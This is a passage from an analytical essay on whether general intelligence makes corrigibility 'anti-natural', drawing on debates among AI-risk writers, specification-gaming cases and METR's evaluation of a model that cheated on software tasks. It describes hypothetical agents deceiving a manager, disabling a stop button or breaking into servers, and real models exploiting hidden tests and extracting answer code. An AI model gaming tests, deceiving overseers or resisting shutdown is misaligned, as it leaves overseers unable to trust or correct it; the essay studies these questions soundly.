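The factory agent with a history goal is more like the mother than the resolute planner. It doesn't have to hold itself to a plan it would now prefer to drop, because it still cares how it has treated the manager. Suppose it misled her in June and its goal gives weight to owning up. In July it tells her, while an agent that had been honest carries on with production, even if both factories have the same steel, orders and number of pumps. The two agents' choices violate separability if outcomes consist only of pumps, but both agents can satisfy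 it and every other axiom of expected utility if outcomes include whether the manager ever learned the truth. Hammond's argument constrains how an agent's choices fit together once someone has decided what its outcomes contain. To conclude that an intelligent agent will care only about the pumps, one needs a further reason, from the tasks such agents have to perform or the way developers train them.

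## Why think that general intelligence must pursue outcomes?

Yudkowsky also argues that an agent can solve very hard problems only by searching for ways to bring about results, and that such a search will not stay within the principal's restrictions. He debated this with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in a written dialogue that Soares moderated in September 2021. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very difficult but doubted that people would have to face the hardest version of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argued for a similar conclusion from how certain AI algorithms work.

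None of these texts sets the argument out in numbered steps. Yudkowsky also asked readers of the dialogue not to call any one point his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. A reconstruction from all three looks like this:

1. Hard problems need plans that nobody has written down.
2. An agent can find such plans only by searching for actions that lead to a result.
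3. The search works the same way in every domain, so an agent that can do it for one hard problem can do it for others.
4. The search treats whatever stands between the agent and the result as an obstacle to get round, and the principal's restrictions are such obstacles.
5. Therefore, corrigibility works against the very thing that makes the agent capable.

The search is consequentialist planning. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky describes it as abstractly as he can so that people will recognise it in many places. If *R*(*a*) is the predicted result of action *a*, and *S* is a function that scores results, the agent looks for an *a* that makes *S*(*R*(*a*)) large. For the factory agent, *a* might be a contract with a steel supplier, *R*(*a*) the predicted state of the warehouse in December, and *S*(*R*(*a*)) the number of pumps in it. The formula doesn't specify what *R*(*a*) includes or which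 results *S* scores highly.

### Plans that nobody has written down

Byrnes argues that random actions would almost never found an innovative company and run it for years, so an AI that does this must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice. One is consequentialist planning, which AI systems get from model-based planning or from reinforcement learning (training by reward). The other is imitation, where a system learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does it. He believes that large language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

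The obvious objection to the claim that general intelligence must pursue outcomes is that a system could imitate people instead. Byrnes replies that people invented language, science and industry without examples to copy. Suppose millions of language models were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that errors would accumulate unless this selection depended on results, and that over the centuries such selection would dilute what the models had learned from human text.

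A commenter asked why a model could not imitate how people invent things. People in the box would also keep the ideas that worked, but they would bring their social instincts with them, so their planning for results would not be ruthless. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not how Joe changes over the month, at least not well enough to generalise to a subject missing from its training data. That is an empirical claim about the models of early 2026, and the same commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning already made up a growing share of their training. Byrnes does not think his conclusion depends on who is right, since he expects any system that passes the test to do so by planning for results. Even so, the exchange weakens his division into two explanations, because an agent can search for new plans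 and still judge them by standards it picked up from people.

Ngo objected in the 2021 dialogue that some very hard problems have nothing to do with the outside world. He thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky conceded that his model of intelligence did not rule out a shallow system that proved the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of patterns and searching very deeply. He said that human mathematics still involves many goals, because people prove small theorems on the way to large ones, and that a machine would need something to direct its search in the same way. But he thought that part of the machine might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

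Yudkowsky denied that proving theorems would be enough, because he could think of no way to use proofs alone to stop other people from building a dangerous AI. He thought empirical science was a much trickier task. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world. It may also have to design experiments, which means searching for set-ups whose consequences will distinguish one hypothesis from another. And humans have to understand and judge its conclusions, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Ngo replied that most of these are matters of degree, and that an AI could analyse data from a particle collider without knowing much about itself or about how to get things done. Yudkowsky agreed that analysing data the AI had no part in producing would be less dangerous than active science.

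The first two premises are plausible, but they establish less than they seem to. The "result" that an agent searches for may be a valid proof, and a search for proofs never involves the plant manager. To reach a conclusion about the stop button, the argument also needs the claim that the search carries over from one domain to another.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compares these abilities to driving cars of different colours. Nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but cannot drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. One might, however, train a system that can drive both but refuses to drive blue cars. Part of his evidence that abilities overlap in this way comes from humans, whose ancestors evolved to chip handaxes and deal with one another. The same brains now design cars and prove theorems, although no part of the brain evolved for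 either.

Ngo answered that humans seek power largely because they evolved in a harsh environment and in societies that rewarded those who gained power. Their genes could also pass on very little knowledge, so each person had to learn a great deal for themselves, which made people good at unfamiliar tasks. Training a neural network on mathematics or science puts much less pressure on it to seek power. He suggested that such training might produce an agent that reasons superbly for a few days and then forgets what it is doing, because it never needed a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied that a limit on the training tasks need not limit the finished system. His example was Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and still worked at about 4,000.

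Neither of them could say much about what the abilities have in common. Yudkowsky said that he had repeatedly failed to explain it and that people might need to work through exercises to see it. He argued instead that someone who doesn't know what two abilities share will think them more separate than they are. Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, for example, might assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. So the argument from ignorance gives little support to the view that the abilities are linked or to the view that they are separate.

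MacDermott and Gillen, in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, discuss an AI that can carry out a novel six-month research project in machine learning. It runs short of computing power and could get more by breaking into a server with spare GPUs (the processors that such research uses). MacDermott thinks the AI might see no reason to do this. It may have learned to combine the habits of human researchers in new ways, so that it plans for results within its research but doesn't use everything it knows when it plans. He distinguishes how much a system understands from how much of that understanding it uses to plan. For example, a program could choose its chess moves by looking ahead but choose its jokes by repeating old ones, without considering the jokes' effect.

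Jeremy Gillen grants that this separation holds for less capable systems, but he thinks it disappears in systems that can do research. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, acquire it, and use it to plan. An AI capable of real discoveries must have learned this habit in thousands of settings, so it would be strange if the habit failed only when the useful knowledge was about other people's GPUs. He also claims that any novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the AI's training data than the break-in does. MacDermott had no refutation, though both wanted a better way than intuition to measure that difference.

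MacDermott preferred to speak of the AI's propensity to break in rather than its capability, and Gillen said he had meant propensity. But Gillen's argument supports a claim about capability much better. A doctoral student who can finish a novel project can also work out how to steal computing time, but very few steal it. Gillen gives good reason to think that an AI capable of research will find a plan to break in. Whether it acts on that plan depends on how it scores the plan, and the breadth of its search does not determine the score.

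### When is a restriction an obstacle?

Yudkowsky and Soares connect search to incorrigibility in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Solving problems in the real world means finding strategies that the programmers did not foresee and working around obstacles. They argue that finding a clever technical solution takes the same type of thinking as evading a programmer's constraints. Programmers could have the AI suspend part of its problem-solving whenever they try to correct it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect such exceptions to be fragile.

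Many simple systems have shown this sort of cleverness. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* describes a student who used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The winning program played moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning and planning exploit well-meant rules in the same way, so that an agent trained to treat lying as bad learns instead that getting caught lying is bad.

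However, something is an obstacle only relative to the agent's goal. Suppose the plant manager must approve every night shift. If the factory agent asks her and accepts her answer, it will make 90,000 pumps. If it runs nights without asking, it will make 100,000. If it runs nights and logs them as "maintenance tests", which wastes a little time, it will make 98,000. The table gives each plan's score under three goals: one that counts only pumps, one that deducts 30,000 for any unapproved night shift, and one that makes the same deduction but defines "night shift" so that it excludes maintenance tests.

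| Plan | Pumps only | Deduction, sound definition | Deduction, faulty definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager and accept her answer | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Run nights without asking | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Run nights as "maintenance tests" | 98,000 | 68,000 | 98,000 |

The agent runs the same search in every column. If it counts only pumps, the manager's approval is an obstacle, so the agent bypasses her. With the sound definition, it asks her and can still be fully inventive in solving problems with steel, repairs and shift patterns. With the faulty definition, it finds the loophole, and a better search would find a smaller loophole.

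The fourth premise is therefore true of restrictions that are outside the agent's goal or that the goal describes badly. The second case is the problem of the agent that looks for deceptions its penalty doesn't cover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, calls this "nearest unblocked neighbor" and treats it as perhaps the most central worry in the literature. The weight of a restriction also matters. As with the forged pressure readings, too small a penalty will not stop the agent, but Carlsmith warns that an absolute prohibition may let tiny chances of breaking the rule dominate its decisions. He recommends finite weights, and also limiting what the agent can do so that it has fewer ways around a restriction.

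But these are difficulties in describing and instilling a goal, and outcome goals have them too. The program that crashed its opponent, for example, had a badly described outcome goal. Gillen, one of the pessimists, accepts that an agent that plans for results under strict prohibitions can exist and be stable, but he thinks getting the prohibitions into an AI is about as hard as getting the right outcomes into it.

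### From planning for results to having one goal

An agent can constantly plan for results without always wanting any particular result. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* introduces this point with a laboratory rat that has learned to walk to a lever when a note sounds. If the rat starts six steps from the lever instead of three, it walks six steps, and if barriers block its path, it may find a way round them. It makes sense to say that the rat has a goal in this set-up, but it doesn't follow that it has the same goal in every set-up.

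The essay grants that developers are training AI systems to overcome obstacles in this way. What it calls *consequentialist planning* is more demanding than the sense used so far. It means that the AI forms preferences about outcomes that last beyond the task in hand and stay the same from task to task, and that it chooses its actions mainly to satisfy them. The essay finds that arguments for this usually support only the weaker of two claims:

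- for every task, there is some outcome that the AI pursues;
- there is some outcome that the AI pursues in every task.

A generally intelligent system could pursue an outcome in every task without pursuing the same outcome in all of them. A good taxi driver gets round roadworks on the way to the airport and again on the way to the hospital, but that doesn't mean she wants all her passengers to end up in the same place.

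*Two Tales* also reconstructs a reply on Yudkowsky's behalf. If an AI reliably produces useful work across many tasks, something in it must pick out the useful actions by applying the same standard each time. *Two Tales* accepts this, but argues that the standard could be "do the task requested, in a helpful and honest way". An AI with this standard would plan ahead if asked to make sure that someone is on time for a meeting next Thursday, or to investigate a scientific question. The outcomes it planned for would come from those requests.

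Human beings are the best evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that humans are generally capable without having one fixed goal that everything else about them serves. People take up goals, pursue them cleverly, and revise or abandon them on reflection. Yudkowsky's view is that humans contain fragments of consequentialist planning, and that whenever they succeed at something, they do so through those fragments. If a person gets food in one environment and again in a different one, something in her must be searching for actions that lead to food. This is a good argument that competence comes from planning, but it doesn't address nostalgebraist's point, which is about the goals that the planning serves.

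In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes says that human brains choose actions purely by reinforcement learning and search, the same methods he expects to produce ruthless machines. He attributes the difference to an unusual reward function that evolution gave humans and that nobody yet knows how to write for an AI. If he is right, these methods do not determine an agent's goals, and general intelligence can come with real concern for other people. His conclusion is then about what engineers currently know how to do rather than about intelligence itself, though it may still be as alarming as he thinks.

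A commenter on *Two Tales* argued that limiting an agent's goals to its current task helps less than one might hope. An AI that cares only about the current task could build a second AI before the task ends, and the second could carry on indefinitely. Or a single unlucky prompt could turn one copy of the AI into a maximiser of something, which then arranges for other copies to receive the same prompt. The objection is fair, and it shows that the argument has two gaps. The essay focuses on the gap between having a goal for each task and having one goal for all of them. The other gap, between planning for a result and caring about nothing else, can arise within a single task. The factory agent that cut the wire to its stop button had a goal that ran only until 31 December, but until then it cared only about pumps.

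Instrumental convergence doesn't close either gap by itself. *Two Tales* distinguishes having some reason to protect a goal from having the strongest reason to do so. Someone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people who like money don't rob banks, because of everything else they care about. Concluding that an agent will protect its goal at its principal's expense requires assuming that it cares most about outcomes, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

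### What "anti-natural" claims

Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it runs counter to the kind of machinery behind powerful general intelligence. They predict that trying to make something both very capable and very corrigible will probably break one or both properties. In the earlier dialogue, Yudkowsky had said that corrigibility is contrary to the structure of things that are good at optimisation.

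This is persuasive partly because, if instrumental convergence holds, few goals lead to corrigible behaviour. But Harms uses an analogy to show that it doesn't follow that such behaviour is hard to train. Hardly any goal calls for driving in circles, since people drive to get somewhere. Yet it is easy to train an agent to drive in circles, because its trainers reward it for doing so rather than picking its goal at random.

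The analogy counters the argument from rarity, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is as easy to train as driving in circles. Anyone can see whether a car is circling, and the trainers want the same behaviour later that they see in training. Corrigibility has to hold in situations that the trainers cannot safely stage, such as one where the agent could get away with resisting. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that training may produce "brittle proxies" for corrigibility, which look right in tests and fail once the AI is more powerful. Moreover, an agent that wants to complete as many laps as possible has an outcome goal, and it will resist anyone who tries to stop the car. The ease of training an agent to circle therefore tells us little about how it would respond to someone trying to stop it.

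Yudkowsky had another reason for thinking obedience less natural than, say, a desire for paperclips. He asked why, if following rules is as good as aiming at results, a book of regulations is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. His answer is that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rule book that worked as well as a planner would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo accepted all of this but said he wasn't proposing to replace planning with rules. He doubted that a high-level goal about results is any more natural for a mind than one such as obedience. An obedient agent can plan as flexibly as any other when it works out what its principal means and how to do it, so the rule-book argument supports planning but doesn't show which kind of goal is more natural.

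Yudkowsky later suggested that the only way to see why corrigibility is unnatural might be to keep trying to design an agent that lets people press its shutdown button, and to watch each design fail. He compared people who respond with yet another design to inventors of perpetual motion machines. The comparison is too generous to his side, because corrigibility has no equivalent of the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists can state exactly and apply to engines that nobody has built yet. The failed designs he has in mind are mostly agents that maximise expected utility, and results about such agents depend heavily on what their utility functions are allowed to refer to.

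Readers also disagree about how strong Yudkowsky's claim is. In *Foom and Doom 2*, Byrnes suggests that Yudkowsky calls corrigibility anti-natural because he expects a superintelligence to care only about future outcomes. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky never says this, and might well accept an agent that cares about other things too. If the commenter is right, "anti-natural" is a claim about difficulty. An agent could have history goals, but its search for results would keep weakening them. Carlsmith describes a looser version, in which advanced minds strongly tend to do their own thing instead of serving someone else's will forever. He regards this as mostly a restatement of instrumental convergence, in which case it adds no new evidence.

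### Will developers supply the goals themselves?

Even if intelligence does not itself produce lasting goals about outcomes, developers might add them because they are useful. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes argues that nobody lands on the moon without explicitly wanting to, and that people work on reinforcement learning and planning because they want machines that can do such things. If their machines do not form explicit long-term goals about the real world, he expects the researchers to treat this as a defect and keep working until they fix it.

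Carlsmith takes this more seriously than the idea that such goals will appear by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with many preferences will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that one such preference doesn't determine what the AI does, because the AI may have stronger inhibitions or too much to lose if it fails. The argument works only if seizing power has almost no downside for the AI, and he sees no reason to assume this about AIs of middling ability, which are the ones he most wants to use.

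He agrees that companies will want AIs that pursue results over years with some tenacity, but he doubts that there is much commercial demand for AIs that pursue results over the whole future of the universe. Many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, don't require long-term goals. For jobs that do, he thinks customers want an AI that follows instructions, including instructions to achieve a particular result.

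In Carlsmith's model, such an AI checks whether each available action follows the instructions and rejects any that doesn't. It does not try to maximise how many instructions it follows over time. Suppose the plant manager tells the factory agent to shut down for good. An agent that maximised the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to ignore her, so that it could obey thousands of later orders. Carlsmith's agent would shut down, because doing so follows the instruction it has now. If she instead tells it to fill the warehouse by December, it plans hard to meet that deadline because planning is part of obeying her, much as a kind person who sets out to save a child plans for the child's survival because that is part of being kind. The agent doesn't value a full warehouse for its own sake or as a means to some later result.

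This answers the claim that useful AI must have outcome goals of the dangerous sort, but the tension remains. Once the agent is planning for December, whether it avoids each forbidden way of getting more pumps depends on how well it understood its instructions and how much weight it gives them. Carlsmith concedes this, and also that the restrictions make the AI less effective. An AI that may not break the law while making money for its owner will find it harder to make money wherever it could have broken the law and got away with it. How much harder depends on what the forbidden strategies would have added to the permitted ones.

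## What does freedom to choose any strategy add?

A ban on some strategies can never raise the best score available to an agent. Let *A* be the set of all its strategies, *B* the subset that the ban leaves, and *S*(*x*) the score of strategy *x*. Every strategy in *B* is also in *A*, so

max of *S* over *B* ≤ max of *S* over *A*.

The two sides are equal if the ban still allows a top-scoring strategy. If the most productive way to run the pump factory is honest, forbidding dishonest plans doesn't reduce the number of pumps made. This inequality is the sound part of the argument that corrigibility must reduce capability, but it doesn't show how large the reduction is. That depends on how widely the scores differ and which strategies the ban removes.

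Suppose an agent has 100 strategies whose scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, *n* such scores divide the interval into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and the best score lies one gap below 1, so its expected value is *n*/(*n* + 1). For 100 strategies this is 100/101, or about 0.990. Forbidding half of the strategies at random lowers the expected best score by about 0.01, to 50/51.

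Scores can also have a *heavy tail*, with a few strategies scoring far above the rest. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that a score exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* of at least 1. Three quarters of the scores are below 2, but one in a hundred is above 10 and one in ten thousand is above 100. The expected best of *n* scores is roughly √(π*n*). It is about 17.7 for 100 strategies and 12.6 for 50, so the same random ban now lowers the expected best score by about 29%. Starting with more strategies doesn't reduce this percentage, because halving *n* always divides √*n* by √2. With evenly spread scores, by contrast, the loss falls to about 0.001 for a thousand strategies.

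Banning a random half of the strategies leaves the best one available half the time. But the restrictions people impose on an agent aren't random, and they may rule out the highest-scoring strategies. The table gives the expected best score under three bans.

| Spread of the 100 scores | No ban | Ban on a random half | Ban on the single best | Ban on the best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.495 |
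| Pareto, exponent 2 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

With the heavy tail, losing the single best strategy lowers performance more than losing fifty at random. Anyone who argues that corrigibility greatly reduces capability therefore has to show that a few strategies do far better than the rest, and that those few are incorrigible. People who expect an AI to gain vastly more by seizing control than by doing its job well believe both claims.

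The example treats the scores as independent, but in practice similar strategies tend to have similar scores. If the plant manager's ban on unapproved night shifts leaves out "maintenance tests", it reduces pump production very little, but it also protects very little. A ban that covered all the similar strategies would protect more and might reduce production more. All of this assumes that corrigibility removes strategies from the agent's set, which isn't obvious for an agent that has corrigibility among its own goals.

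### The best strategy an agent can find

The inequality compares the best strategies that exist, but an agent can use only the best one it finds. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that learns a new way of walking after an injury, such as the loss of a leg. Thirty-six numbers describe each gait. A standard search method that could try any combination of them did not find a gait that worked. The researchers also simulated about 40 million gaits beforehand and kept the best one of each type, about 13,000 in all. An injured robot that chose only among those typically needed about eight trials and a minute to find a working gait. With a leg missing, it reached a median speed of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait.

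The 13,000 gaits probably exclude some faster ones, but the robot would not have found those in time. A restriction can therefore improve performance if it removes mostly bad strategies and the agent has little time to search. However, it took 40 million simulations to work out which gaits to keep. We also shouldn't expect the same benefit from corrigibility, because people forbid an agent to deceive them out of worry that deception would work, rather than to save it from trying strategies that fail.

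### When the score is not what the designer wanted

A higher score also may not mean a better result. Suppose the factory's owners score the agent by the number of pumps that a scanner counts at the warehouse door. Ordinary production gives 90,000 counted pumps and 90,000 real ones. The agent could instead send a single pump past the scanner 500,000 times. Forbidding this trick lowers the agent's best score by 410,000 but gives the owners 89,999 more pumps. The inequality holds for the score, but it does not apply to the number of real pumps, because the agent was not maximising that number.

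This is specification gaming, and the best-known examples come from simulated robots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who use *evolutionary algorithms*, which copy a population of designs with random changes, score them, keep the high scorers and repeat.

In 1994, Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to design creatures made of connected blocks, with a small network of sensors and simulated nerves to drive their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The algorithm produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body has a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls, and some creatures added a somersault to travel further. The simulator was working correctly, but the score counted speed from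 falling as well as from walking. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before he started to measure.

Lehman and colleagues tell of similar surprises with other causes, some of them welcome.

| What the researchers rewarded | What they got | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming fast | Creatures that twitched small body parts | Simulator fault: errors in calculating fast movements gave the creatures free energy |
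| Raising the centre of gravity, as a measure of jumping | Tall towers that stood still | Specification error |
| Raising the block that started lowest, also as a measure of jumping | A long pole with a heavy head, which toppled and swung its foot into the air | Specification error |
| Moving a soft body along the ground | Tiny bodies that vibrated their way forward | Simulator fault: it used coarser time steps for small bodies and missed their collisions with the ground |
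| Stopping a landing aircraft gently | Enormous braking forces | Simulator fault: numbers too large to store became zero |
| Following a trail of food without stepping off the end | An organism that counted its steps | Useful discovery |
| Driving towards a light | Robots that approached it by spinning | Useful discovery: spinning coped better with differences between robots |

### The robot that walked on its elbows

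Another well-known case, the elbow-walking robot, comes from the simulations behind Cully's six-legged machine. The researchers sorted gaits by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for every combination. They never gave the robot the objective of minimising foot contact. One combination was 0% for all six feet. The team thought that no gait could fit it, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

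Lehman and colleagues rightly class this as a valid solution, since the robot met the condition and moved without exploiting a simulator fault. The result also shows the effect of restricting strategies, because requiring one combination of foot contacts rules out every other way of walking. Even under the strictest requirement, the search found a way to move. The researchers had overestimated how much the restriction would limit the robot because they couldn't think of the strategies that remained.

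In another experiment in the collection, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm to push a small box around clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and got stuck in it. A different team accidentally disabled an arm's main motor when they changed their simulator. Even with this restriction, the arm reached its target by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot, but evolution took five times as long as before.

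These two cases support the pessimists' claim that a strong search finds ways around restrictions. If the gripper had been disabled for safety, the safety measure would have failed. The cases also give us reason to doubt that restrictions usually do much to limit a capable searcher. Both points apply to corrigibility, where a loose restriction may reduce capability only slightly because the agent can get around it.

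### Odd gaits that were not loopholes

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They rewarded simulated bodies mainly for moving forward along obstacle courses, with a small penalty for effort and some terms for keeping upright or near the middle of the track. A simple two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although the researchers did not reward either movement directly. A designer who prescribed each movement would have had to think of these useful ones first.

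A humanoid body with 28 ways of moving produced odder gaits, some of which Heess and colleagues call entertaining but "visually unsatisfactory". They offer two explanations. The task left many details of movement open, so quite different gaits could earn similar rewards. Training could also get stuck in a *local optimum*, a gait that no small change improves even though better gaits exist. Some differences between training runs came with differences in final performance, which suggests local optima, but others did not.

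In the first explanation, the researchers cared about how the humanoid looked but left that out of the reward. In the second, the humanoid scored less than it could have. Neither involves a trick that beats normal walking. A strange strategy is therefore weak evidence that freedom of strategy improved performance, because a poor search produces strange strategies too. In some runs, the researchers also restricted the humanoid by ending the attempt as soon as its head came within 1.1 metres of the ground, which in effect excluded crawling. It still learned to cross gaps and find its way around walls.

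### Large gains and real gains

Some of the largest gains in score in Lehman and colleagues' collection came from errors. The toppling pole improved the jumping score almost tenfold. An algorithm playing the video game Q\*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and the points accumulate, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. A design for a telescope or camera lens system scored twice as well as its rivals but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The gain was smaller but real for Cully's uninjured physical robot, which discovered gaits about 30% faster than the hand-designed one.

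These anecdotes can't show how often each kind of gain occurs, particularly as the editors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. But they do affect how to read the Pareto row in the first table. Banning the top strategies loses nothing that anyone wants if those strategies are blinking platforms and toppling poles, even though a heavy tail in the scores might lead a designer to conclude that the ban would be ruinous. An unusually high score is therefore a reason to check how the agent got it before estimating how much useful performance a restriction would remove.

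Some heavy tails reflect real value. Some inventions and companies can be worth far more than typical ones, and a company that rules out an honest but unusual business plan may miss out on a fortune. The measured score alone doesn't show whether an extreme result reflects real value or an error.

### Selected by results without planning for them

The falling creatures had no idea of speed or of the rules, although Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, describes outtakes from his work as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". His algorithm compared the creatures' results, typically kept the best fifth of a population of 300, and filled the other places with altered offspring of those it kept. Taller bodies fell faster, so they scored higher and had more descendants.

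The process that produces a system can keep or strengthen whatever has led to good results. This is selection by outcome, and it doesn't require the system itself to pursue an outcome. A system pursues an outcome only if it does consequentialist planning.

The other robots are mostly similar. Each of Cully's gaits is a list of 36 numbers that set the rhythm of the joints, so it can't contain a goal. The humanoid of Heess and colleagues is less clear, because its network receives the shape of the ground ahead and adjusts the robot's movements to suit. During training, a second network predicts future reward, and the algorithm uses the predictions to decide which actions to make more likely. The finished controller doesn't need those predictions. Its design doesn't make it compare the results of several actions before taking one, although a large enough network might learn to do something similar.

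As with natural selection, the difference between a planner and an evolved creature shows when the situation changes. A planner that wanted to move fast would look for another way to move if it learned that Sims had started measuring speed after the fall. A tall creature would fall over as before and then lie still. Sims needed further rounds of selection to get a creature that walked.

Selection by outcome can also defeat a test without anyone intending it. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs, wanted to stop his population from evolving to copy itself faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying rates rose again. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and to stop copying themselves when they received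 them. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so many of them still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

Ofria deleted the programs that revealed their speed, so the survivors appeared to be hiding their abilities from him, although they had no plan to deceive him. This is evidence that selection can produce behaviour that defeats oversight, but it does not show that the programs wanted anything, let alone that general intelligence requires outcome goals.

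The same applies to the robots, which don't show that a search for results must produce something that itself searches for results. Selection by outcome can produce planners, as human evolution did, and may be more likely to do so when the tasks are long and varied. Falling blocks can't settle whether training produces planners under those conditions. But a trained system can be unsafe without pursuing outcomes. If it evades a shutdown test for the same reason that Ofria's programs evaded theirs, the people relying on the test are no better off than if it had planned the evasion.

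### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

The same problem now occurs in capability tests of agents built on language models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In June it reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model tested with the same agent set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

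METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. The result depends almost entirely on how one counts the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
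| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The first figure comes from its standard method, but it may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

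Counting the runs as successes raises the estimate about 24-fold without any change in what the model did. Points gained by cheating don't show added capability, because the test is supposed to predict how the model will do on other work. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks as intended and copies the answers to 30 more from a hidden file, scoring 80. A company then gives it 100 new, similar jobs with no answer file. The model will complete about 50 of them, plus however many of the jobs like the copied 30 it could have done by itself. Finding a hidden file is also an ability, and may be a valuable one in computer security, but the test wasn't meant to measure it.

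The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours also doesn't measure how much capability the model would lose if it were forbidden to cheat. The lower figure counts every task on which it cheated as a failure, but a model that could not cheat would presumably attempt those tasks honestly and solve some. To measure that loss, someone would have to block the exploits and run the tasks again, or train a version of the model that doesn't use them.

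A horizon 24 times as long also does not mean 24 times the ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rises with length, but outside that range it rises more steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

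### Is this cheating the pursuit of an outcome?

GPT-5.6 Sol resembles a planner more than Sims's creatures do. An exploit in an early submission helps only if the model uses what it learns in a later one. METR also observed that the model reasoned about the test environment. It is reasonable to say that the model was pursuing a good score on the task in front of it, but that doesn't imply it has a goal that persists across tasks.

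The tendency also varies widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety: 78% for Grok, 75% each for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind the test, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. METR likewise thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks affected the rate it found.

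If a few words can change how often a model cheats, its capability alone doesn't fix that rate. In the same article, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rank at the top of another of the Center's tests, which uses real freelance jobs. They do passable work on about a fifth of those jobs, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. This is some evidence that a developer can have capable models without a high rate of cheating, but it isn't strong, because the two tests may not have used the same models and a low rate on CheatBench could partly reflect cheating that the test doesn't detect.

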